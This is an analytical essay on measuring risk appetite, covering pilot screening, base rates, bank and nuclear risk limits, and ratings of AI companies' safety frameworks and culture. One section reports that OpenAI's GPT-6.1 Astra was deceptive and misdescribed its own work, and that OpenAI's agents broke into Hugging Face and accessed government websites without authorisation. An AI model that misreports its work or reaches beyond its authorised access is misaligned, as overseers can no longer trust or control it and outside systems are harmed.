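Hunter also developed an attitude questionnaire with statements such as "I would duck below minimums to get home", meaning to descend lower than the rules allow in poor visibility. Hyde and Cross (2018), in *The Relationship Between Pilot Attitudes and the Execution of Flight Safety Checklists*, gave it to 109 pilots and found no significant link with their use of checklists. But all of them agreed that checklists are necessary, 100 of them strongly, which left little variation for the questionnaire to predict. Hyde and Cross also describe a study of 275 Indian Army helicopter pilots, in which pilots with riskier attitudes reported more hazardous events.

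The wider record of personality tests in aviation is unimpressive. Martinussen (2005), in *Selection of pilots and air traffic controllers*, found that ability tests and work samples predict performance, while personality tests have lower and sometimes doubtful validity. Boldness may even help people qualify. Hunter cites a study of US Navy flight students in which those who took more risks in a game were slightly more likely to pass training, although a larger Air Force study found no such link.

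### Screening pilots and nuclear workers

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, convened experts to recommend changes. Their report, *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525*, states that the co-pilot had undergone a medical assessment and a psychological evaluation before he was selected for training. He became mentally ill during the training.

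The group nevertheless recommended a psychological evaluation for all airline pilots before they enter service. It did not recommend repeating the full evaluation, because the evidence did not suggest any benefit from doing so. The European Commission (2018) turned the recommendations into law, and the requirement took effect in 2021.

According to the CAA's *Guidance Material for the Psychological Assessment of Pilots Relating to CAT.GEN.MPA.175* (2020), airlines must assess pilots' mental abilities, personality, professional competence and social skills, but a robust job interview can be enough. Personality tests are optional, and the CAA expected many airlines to change little or nothing. The assessment is explicitly not clinical. It could help an airline avoid pilots unsuited to the job, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, who had already passed a similar assessment.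 Pilots crash airliners on purpose too rarely for accident statistics to show whether the assessment works.

The other changes, which include peer support programmes for pilots and random drug and alcohol tests, fit the case better. According to EASA, doctors miss most conditions that arise between a pilot's examinations unless the pilot reports them. Better tests would not fully solve this. EASA's *Report on the review of diagnostic measures* points out that tests can't diagnose a mental disorder on their own and that very few have been validated for pilots.

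US nuclear plants go further. Under NRC rules, anyone who wants unescorted access to a plant must take a standardised psychological test, and a score beyond a preset threshold leads to an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist. The plant also checks the person's criminal, financial and employment history. Once someone has access, supervisors and colleagues must watch for and report worrying changes in behaviour.

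This screening is meant to establish that people are trustworthy and reliable, for example that they are unlikely to sabotage the plant. It isn't designed to identify people who will accept an unclear test result. Plant managers also can't easily check whether the screening rejects the right people, because they never see how those people would have behaved.

### Ten reckless people in a thousand

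Even with a good test, it is hard to identify people with a rare trait. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 staff, of whom ten are dangerously reckless. The company uses a test with 80% *sensitivity*, meaning it flags 80% of the reckless people, and 90% *specificity*, meaning it clears 90% of everyone else.

| | Reckless | Not reckless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| **Cleared** | 2 | 891 | 893 |
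| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 flagged people, or 7.5%, are reckless. If the company fires everyone it flags, it loses 99 innocent people and keeps two reckless ones. Specificity would have to be about 99.2% for half of the flagged people to be reckless.

A company could use the test only to decide whom to interview, much as nuclear plants do. If the interview is as accurate as the test and its mistakes are unrelated to the test's, about 16 people will remain under suspicion, six of them reckless. That is much better, but the process now misses four reckless people. The interviewer is also likely to repeat some of the test's mistakes, especially after seeing the test result.

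And 80% sensitivity is very generous. If test scores and recklessness both follow a bell curve, a test would have to correlate with recklessness at about 0.7 to perform this well. At 0.3, a good result for a temperament test, it would catch about three of the ten reckless people while still flagging around 100 people. If a group of 20 decides on releases and has the same share of reckless people, the original test would flag two of them on average, and most likely neither would be reckless.

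### The person or the situation

The calculation assumes that some people are reckless and others aren't. The psychologist Walter Mischel challenged this kind of assumption in 1968. He reviewed decades of research and argued that personality measures rarely correlate above about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation.

A 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson shows how strongly a situation can affect behaviour. They sent 40 trainee priests and ministers past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The students' answers about their religious outlook did not predict who would stop. Product launch deadlines also put people in a hurry.

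Blais and Weber found that willingness to take risks varied seven times as much within a person, from one activity to another, as it did between people. Some people could still be consistently more cautious than others, because part of the variation within each person comes from differences between the activities themselves. Most people, for example, are more willing to speak up in a meeting than to keep a stranger's wallet.

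Defenders of dispositions reply that nobody should expect a trait to predict a single act. Suppose any two release decisions by the same person correlate at only 0.1. The average of 20 such decisions would still correlate at 0.69 with the average of another 20. Temperament can therefore predict someone's long-run record fairly well even if it predicts any single decision very poorly.

Both sides can accept these numbers and still disagree, partly because they want to predict different things. A company worried about one dangerous release should look first at the situation, because a rule that gives engineers ten more days applies to whoever holds the job. Temperament may matter more at the top, where fewer rules and bosses constrain people. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that highly structured situations can overpower individual tendencies. A chief executive works in a much looser situation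 and also sets the deadlines that everyone else works under.

### Faking, fairness and privacy

Job applicants have a reason to seem careful, which the participants in Frey and colleagues' study did not. Any pilot who wants to be hired knows what to say about descending below the minimum approach altitude without the runway in sight. Faking does the most harm when the applicant is reckless, because a reckless applicant who lies will pass, while a slightly bold one who answers honestly may fail.

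One remedy is to make people choose between statements that sound equally bad. The FAA's original self-test for hazardous attitudes had a similar format, in which a higher score on one attitude meant a lower score on the others. It could identify a pilot's worst attitude, but not which of two pilots was more dangerous. Asking former colleagues is probably better, though they may hold grudges.

A cut-off score can also be unfair to whole groups. Men and younger adults tend to report more willingness to take risks, so a test that screens out bold applicants will exclude these groups more often, including many people who would have done the job well. Skaggs (2026), writing for an aviation company, raises a related objection with a hypothetical captain who has 12,000 flying hours but fails a computerised test and never gets to show any skill in the simulator. An airline with years of evidence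 about how someone flies seems to have little reason to reject them because of a questionnaire.

Tests for mental illness raise further problems. In the US, a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that a widely used personality test, the MMPI, was a medical examination under disability law, which restricts when employers can use such examinations. Screening can also discourage people from getting help. EASA notes that pilots determined to hide a condition can seek treatment in another country. An AI company that punished staff for admitting to stress or doubt would likewise hear about them less often.

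### AI staff and their leaders

Proposals to vet people at AI companies have mostly been about security. In 2024, the research organisation RAND recommended insider-threat programmes to stop staff from stealing advanced models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes background checks on people with access to the weights. Such checks might reveal a fraud conviction or large debts, but they are little help in predicting whether someone would ship at 17%.

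Senior bankers in Britain need regulators' approval before they take up their posts, and the regulators consider their honesty, competence and financial soundness. A government could do the same for AI executives. This would keep out some plainly unsuitable people, but it wouldn't measure how much risk the others are willing to take.

Many people skip formal vetting and judge AI executives by their interviews, posts and hobbies, which are weak evidence. An executive who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe may be cautious, may want rules that burden rivals, or may want the product to sound powerful. Someone who races cars at weekends isn't necessarily reckless at work, since Frey and colleagues found separate factors for risk-taking in recreation and at work. We also mostly hear about executives whose gambles succeeded, which can lead to outcome bias.

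Professional training doesn't make it much safer to judge someone's temperament from a distance. In 1964, the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, then running for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said no, 657 said yes and 571 said they didn't know enough. The American Psychiatric Association later declared it unethical to give a professional opinion on a public figure's mental health without examining the person.

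Colleagues have seen far more of an executive than the public has, so their testimony about AI leaders deserves more weight, even if some hold grudges. A board can also review the executive's written approvals and waivers, including the ones that turned out fine.

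## Measuring an organisation's risk appetite

Cautious people can work for a company whose board wants to take large risks. To find out how much, an assessor can read the company's documents for its *stated appetite*, the risk it says it will take, or look at its decisions for its *revealed appetite*, the risk they imply. In the launch case, the stated limit is 20%, but by shipping on Friday the company also accepted a roughly 12% chance that the model was actually over that limit.

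### Limits and breach reports in banks

Banks have a lot of experience in stating their risk appetite. In 2013, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, published principles for doing so. A bank first works out its *risk capacity*, the most risk it can take without breaching regulators' capital and liquidity requirements. The board then approves a written risk appetite statement that stays within this capacity. The statement includes numbers, and describes in words the risks that are hard to measure, such as misconduct. Managers divide the total into limits for each business line and type of risk.

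Suppose a board will accept losing $500 million in the kind of bad year that comes once in 25 years. The bond traders might have a limit of $100 million of that loss, and a single desk $10 million. If the desk's estimated loss reaches $11 million, it has breached its limit and someone has to report the breach. The chief risk officer takes serious breaches to the chief executive and the board, who decide whether to cut the position or tolerate the breach.

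Breach reports are very useful to an assessor because they show how stated appetite compares with revealed appetite. Risk limits alone can make an organisation look much more careful than it is, as they did at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Traders in the bank's chief investment office lost about $6.2 billion that year, and a US Senate investigation found that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months. When the office's trades pushed the whole bank over one limit in January, the bank temporarily raised the limit, then adopted a new formula that cut the office's measured risk by about half.

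The banking approach does not account for the harm AI can do to people outside the company. A bank's risk capacity depends on its own capital, and its shareholders take the first losses. An AI model could help someone kill thousands of people who never agreed to the company's risk appetite.

### The nuclear regulator's safety goals

The NRC had to decide how much risk a nuclear plant may impose on its neighbours. In August 1986, it published safety goals, which began with the principle that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. It then gave "significant" a number. For people living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. A similar goal covers cancer deaths. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit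 works out as:

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year

Nobody can measure a risk that small directly. The NRC therefore set goals in later guidance for events inside the plant, such as a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per year of serious damage to a reactor's core. At that limit, 100 reactors would average about one damaged core per century. Engineers estimate the chance by combining failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, and many of the rates come from decades of records. The NRC meant the goals to guide its own rules and did not use them as a requirement for individual plants.

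An AI company can't simply copy the limit on individual risk. Suppose a model had a 1 in 250 chance each year of killing a million people, with the risk spread evenly across the world's 8 billion people. Each person's annual risk would be 1/250 × 1/8,000, or 5 in 10 million, which exactly meets the NRC's goal. Hardly anyone would call such a model acceptable, so the company needs a limit on the risk of the catastrophe itself.

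### What "very little risk" would forbid

Suppose the launch company's board says "we accept very little catastrophic risk". To make this usable, the board has to define what counts as a catastrophe, set a maximum probability over a given period, and specify which activities the limit covers. It might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the company's models, taken together, help cause an attack that kills 1,000 people or more.

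The models it has already released use up half of this, or 0.5 in 10,000. The company's specialists estimate that releasing the new model would add 10 in 10,000 per year if its true score on the cyberattack tasks is above 20%, and 0.1 in 10,000 if it isn't. With a 12% probability that it is above 20%, the release adds:

0.12 × 10 + 0.88 × 0.1 ≈ 1.3 in 10,000 per year

Suppose also that extra monitoring halves the added risk, and that a reassuring result from ten more days of testing would lower the 12% to 2%. The table gives the risks in chances per 10,000 per year.

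| Decision | Added risk | Company total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on Friday without extra monitoring | 1.3 | 1.8 | No |
| Release on Friday with extra monitoring | 0.6 | 1.1 | No |
| Release after a reassuring retest, without extra monitoring | 0.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Release after a retest confirms a score above 20%, with extra monitoring | 5.0 | 5.5 | No |

The limit forbids what the head of release did, even though 17% is below 20%. The company could wait for the retest, find monitoring that cuts the risk by more than 60%, or withdraw an older model to make room under the limit. The wording "very little" would have allowed any of the four decisions.

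The weak point is the specialists' estimate of 10 in 10,000. If they had said 1 in 10,000, the Friday release with monitoring would have passed easily, with a company total of 0.6. AI companies have no equivalent of the failure records for pumps and valves, and estimates of rare disasters can differ as widely as the outbreak forecasts did. A company that wants to ship can probably find an expert whose estimate is low enough. It should therefore decide who makes the estimates, and how to combine them, before it has a model ready to release.

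Even a rough number is useful, because critics can see which assumption to challenge and can add up different companies' limits. If ten companies each accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, together they accept about 1 in 1,000 per year, or about 1% per decade.

### What AI companies have written

No leading AI company appears to have published a limit of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%.

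Much of the problem comes from undefined terms. Google DeepMind, for example, referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining "heightened" or "severe". Some companies did set thresholds for severity. xAI's was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's was thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

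None of the twelve companies said how likely such an outcome could be before they would refuse to go ahead, so their stated tolerances were incomplete. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", for example, would allow a company to accept a 1 in 10 chance of it or to insist on 1 in a million. No company described how it had chosen its tolerance, and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed.

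The same companies did much better at describing how they make release decisions, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. Outsiders can therefore often find out who will decide, but not how much risk those people would accept. A company might have a private figure for this, which would help its own staff but not outsiders.

Google and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks since then, but neither revision seems to fix this. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google can publicly release a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability once it judges that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". Google lists the factors it will consider, including how well the safeguards work and how often related incidents have happened, but it sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some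 level of subjective analysis". The new version also tracks some less severe risks. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now plans to publish a report every three to six months assessing the overall risk from its models. Anthropic (2026) does not give a maximum for that risk, so readers could learn how risky the company thinks its models are without knowing what level of risk would make it stop.

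### Reading appetite from decisions

Because companies write down so little about their risk appetite, assessors have to rely more on what companies do. Assessors can count how often a company waives or shortens tests, delays or cancels launches, and changes earlier commitments.

None of these counts means much alone. Three waivers would be alarming if a company required four tests, but might be fine if it required 400. A company with no waivers may have rules so loose that nobody needs one. Delays often have nothing to do with safety, and they are hard to compare between companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models, while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough to continue. The difference could mean that Anthropic had a larger appetite for risk, or that it had better safeguards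 and therefore less risk.

The amount a company gives up for safety is more informative about its risk appetite. Suppose ten more days of testing would cost the launch company $5 million in sales and cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 0.5 in 10,000. If it declines to wait, it acts as though avoiding the catastrophe were worth less than $100 billion ($5 million/0.00005).

However, this assumes that the company knew both figures. The head of release may not have seen the danger, and Hunter distinguished failing to see a danger from accepting it. Forecasts written down before the decision would show whether the head of release saw the danger and accepted it, or missed it.

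### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's explanation was partly about measurement. Its models had started to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the trials finished. Anthropic also wrote that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It added that it could have made the later requirements easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the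 spirit of the policy.

The company talked more about rivals when it spoke to journalists. Firstpost quotes a statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A sympathetic reader could call this caution, because Anthropic publicly admitted, before the promise came due, that it might be unable to keep it. It also added regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers. Others could call it learning, since the company had spent more than two years finding out that its thresholds were ambiguous. Competitive pressure was probably also a large part of the reason Anthropic dropped the promise, because ambiguity alone doesn't explain it. When a result is unclear, a company can treat the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic says it did with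 its existing safeguards. Doing the same at higher levels could mean stopping while others continued.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. The change from the previous version was somewhat less abrupt than that suggests, because that version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

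The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July. An assessor would have to read each one to see whether it loosened the policy, because the number of revisions would not show this.

### Google DeepMind and other companies' models

Google DeepMind made a related change in a new framework in September 2025. Company executives Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented it as the company's most comprehensive approach yet. Stelling and colleagues found that, unlike the previous version, it let the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk competitors' models already posed.

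The April 2026 version keeps this idea for models that people could misuse. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. It also argues that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

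The argument is reasonable for a single release. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, holding back another achieves little and may send customers to a less careful company. Google could have learned this by watching the market. The clause could even lead to more caution, because staff have to check what is already available and might find that their own model is the most dangerous.

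If every company reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each company is willing to release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. After ten such releases, the riskiest model is 2.6 times as risky as the riskiest one at the start. A fixed limit would prevent this, but Stelling and colleagues also cite an industry group's objection that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Again, the wording is consistent with both a sensible view of risk and a fear of falling behind.

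### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own safety tests. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and telling users about its work.

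The company gave up a planned launch, which looks like caution, but it may also have learned from an earlier incident. Fortune (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI did not find out until a week later. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and held back certain larger runs for longer while it set higher standards for them. After an incident like that, a company has good reason to be more concerned when a model exceeds its authority.

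But OpenAI also faced plenty of pressure, this time to hold back. It made its announcement the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a week after it had paused training its most advanced models, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It also had a commercial reason to hold back, because customers don't want to pay for a model that misreports its work.

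Within days, David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team, resigned. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. A company can rush most of its launches and still cancel one, so his view suggests that a single cancelled launch is poor evidence of a small appetite for risk.

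### Records that could settle it

An assessor could distinguish between these interpretations much better using internal records that have dates than using public statements. The table lists what the assessor might look for in each case.

| Record | Would suggest caution | Would suggest learning | Would suggest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's drafts of the new policy | Staff feared that the old promise gave false reassurance | Staff cited particular tests with unclear results | Staff cited sales that a pause would cost |
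| Google's release decisions that mention other companies' models | Google kept its safeguards even when rivals had none | Google measured how much risk each release added | Google weakened safeguards after a rival did |
| OpenAI's pass marks and scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | The same mark applied to both, and only GPT-6 Astra met it | OpenAI raised the mark after the July break-in, before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI changed the mark after it had seen the scores |

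The files may be open to more than one interpretation, because the same meeting can discuss both an unclear test and a rival's launch. They also need to cover releases that nobody argued about. If an assessor sees only the famous cases, a company that stopped one model but approved ten others with similar results without debate will look careful.

Comparing decisions made under opposite pressures would be especially useful. In September 2026, politicians and industry leaders were calling for restraint, so stopping a model was easier than usual. If OpenAI also holds back a model with similar scores when a rival is about to launch and there is no outside scrutiny, that will be much stronger evidence that it has a limit it is willing to keep at a commercial loss.

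## Rating AI companies' culture from published documents

Outsiders seldom see a company's internal records, so anyone comparing AI companies has to work mostly from what the companies publish. A few organisations have tried to rate culture this way. The most detailed attempt is the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, which also produced the low marks for risk tolerance.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

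Stelling and colleagues adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each criterion has a checklist of what a framework should contain. They scored every company from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), with steps at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a hedged one ("we may consider"). They then took weighted averages within four equally important parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

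One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance, which includes culture. Two more people checked all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. For each of the 780 scores, the team published its reasoning, the relevant quotes and suggestions for improvement, which came to more than 100,000 words in total.

This makes any single score easy to check, but it is harder to tell how reliable the scores are, because the two checkers started from marks a colleague had already given. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that two people working separately would give the same marks. A noise audit would take little effort here, since anyone can download the frameworks.

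Stelling and colleagues also made some slips. They write that eight companies scored 10% or lower on speaking up, but their table of scores lists seven. They praise Google DeepMind for its three named safety councils, although they note elsewhere that the company had removed those names from its framework.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. A company that matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would get 54%.

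### Three culture criteria

Culture makes up 10% of the governance score and therefore only 2.5% of the total. Even so, Anthropic's first-place lead of about one point over OpenAI comes entirely from its higher culture scores.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
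| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

For *tone from the top*, the reviewers looked for a clear statement that the company is strongly committed to managing risks. xAI got 50%, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". The reviewers suggested that xAI could score higher by adding detail on how senior managers signal the need to consider risks in daily work, which it could do without any manager behaving differently.

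A framework scores on *risk culture* if it contains either a commitment to build one or some of its components, such as training and safety drills. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because it wrote about "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its staff, interviewing engineering teams about early signs of risk and running regular safety drills. The few sentences on drills and interviews also counted towards NVIDIA's scores on two other governance criteria. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, NVIDIA's framework doesn't focus solely on catastrophic risk, so some of those daily practices may concern ordinary product risks.

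xAI's 50% is harder to defend. It rests on a possible survey of employees about "important future developments in AI", for which xAI gives capability gains and benchmark results as examples. Staff could answer a survey like that without mentioning safety once. xAI also wrote that after a catastrophic event it might examine whether changes to its safety culture could have prevented it. That seems more relevant, but the reviewers quoted it only under incident response. Anthropic got the same 50% for mandatory training in information security, which probably teaches staff more about protecting passwords than about handling an unclear test result.

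The evidence for *speaking up* is more substantial, and Anthropic and G42 both scored 90% for it. Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches of its policy anonymously, that it would protect them from retaliation, and that reports about the officer in charge of the policy could go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. G42 promised clear reporting channels, possibly anonymous, and prompt responses.

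### What the scores measure

This kind of culture score measures what a company has declared or promised in one document. In Schein's terms, a framework is an artifact that contains some stated values. It can't reveal the company's underlying assumptions, or even what staff think of the stated values.

Suppose the launch company adds a page to its framework about safety drills, an anonymous reporting channel and protection from retaliation. It could easily reach 75% on risk culture and 90% on speaking up. If engineers who ask for delays are still no longer invited to the release meeting, its culture is as bad as before. Boeing had a confidential reporting portal, and many of its employees didn't trust it. A company that matched the best score on each of the three criteria would get 72%, more than any of the twelve companies has now, and it could achieve much of that by copying paragraphs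 from other companies' documents.

Ratings based on published documents can also be too low. SaferAI gave OpenAI only 25% on speaking up because OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising that there will be no retaliation. But OpenAI has published a separate whistleblower policy, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) recommended that Anthropic publish one to match it. SaferAI's low score therefore partly reflects which document OpenAI's commitments appear in.

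Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises, and that outsiders can't tell which without independent audits. They checked whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good, so a company can get credit for hiring auditors who lack the necessary expertise. They also accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves a score of 25% or 50%.

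They argue that companies ought to write these things down. If a framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management, the public has no good reason to assume that the company does better in practice. An earlier SaferAI rating, from 2024, used all of a company's public documents, but this favoured companies that publish a lot. Research papers may also describe something a company tried once and dropped, whereas a framework is a standing commitment and can have legal force. In California, a company can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

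This is a good defence of the study as a rating of commitments. It works best for speaking up, because a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements is specific enough for someone to catch the company breaking it, unlike a promise to take safety seriously. But it doesn't justify calling the result a measure of culture, and a reader who sees "Culture: 58%" next to xAI's name will probably take it as one.

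The scores are also going out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which came out before the company dropped its promise to pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses a much wider range of evidence. The fourth and newest edition of its ratings, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

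- risk assessment (6 indicators)
- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of far more capable AI (4)
- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10)

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute converted these into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

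Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and what happens when people speak up. The last of these is the closest the index comes to measuring safety culture. Reviewers are supposed to judge whether employees feel able to report concerns safely, using leaders' behaviour, past incidents and evidence from third parties. The remaining indicator is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit.

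| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Governance, summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | not rated | F | F | No |

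Looking at conduct as well as documents reveals problems that the policies alone do not show. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They also found that the conduct of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba fell short of their policies.

However, the index depends heavily on which incidents become public. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. A lack of reports may only mean that staff keep quiet, as in Edmondson's hospitals, or that no journalist has asked.

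The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the reviewers more to praise and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company with an excellent safety culture could still disagree with that call.

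We also can't tell how much the experts disagreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could be the average of two Cs or of an A and an F. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, so one reviewer's governance grade might mostly reflect legal structure and another's mostly whistleblowing.

Small changes in the letter grades therefore deserve little attention. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts grade each of the six domains, one expert raising OpenAI by a single step in one domain, such as from C to C+, would add 0.3/(5 × 6), or 0.01, to its overall score, so two such changes would restore the C+.

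The institute concedes that its focus on practices that can be observed and documented may undervalue safety culture. It also has to assume that what companies report officially is true.

### When the raters disagree

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The AI Safety Index also rates Google DeepMind well above Meta.

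Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only explicit commitments, while the other two raters also considered evidence such as safety research and companies' reports on their models. Meta's framework is more explicit about how its models could lead to a catastrophe, and it scored 41% on this to Google DeepMind's 13%. That difference accounts for 2.8 points of the total, far more than Meta's overall lead. The lead also depends on SaferAI's weights. If SaferAI had counted risk treatment twice, Google DeepMind would have been ahead by roughly 22% to 21%.

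The team therefore argues that the ratings complement one another. This is fair, but if they measure different things, none of them can show how safe a company is overall. SaferAI's evidence supports the claim that Meta has written down more than Google DeepMind about how things could go wrong, but not the claim that Meta is safer.

SaferAI's study and the 2026 index disagree more about culture. Five companies appear in both. xAI has the second-highest culture score of the five in SaferAI's study, but the index gives it an F for governance, the lowest grade of the five. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The other four companies are in the same order in both ratings, so xAI alone lowers the rank correlation to 0.4. With only five companies, one company ranked differently can make that much difference.

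The ratings differ partly because the index's governance grade covers legal structure as well as speaking up, and its evidence is newer. But if both ratings reflected the same culture, xAI should not be near the top of one and at the bottom of the other. The index is probably closer to the truth here. Stelling and colleagues themselves point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

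Agreement among the raters is weaker support than it looks, because they share some of their sources. All the overall rankings put Anthropic and OpenAI near the top, but the index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. The nuclear regulator and the industry's own reviewers also agreed about Davis-Besse after looking at much the same evidence.

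The index used SaferAI's indicators, so comparing the two sets of ratings gives a rough check on the scoring. The index's experts gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C−, whereas SaferAI had rated Meta's higher. Both companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so the difference may reflect new text, different judgement or both.

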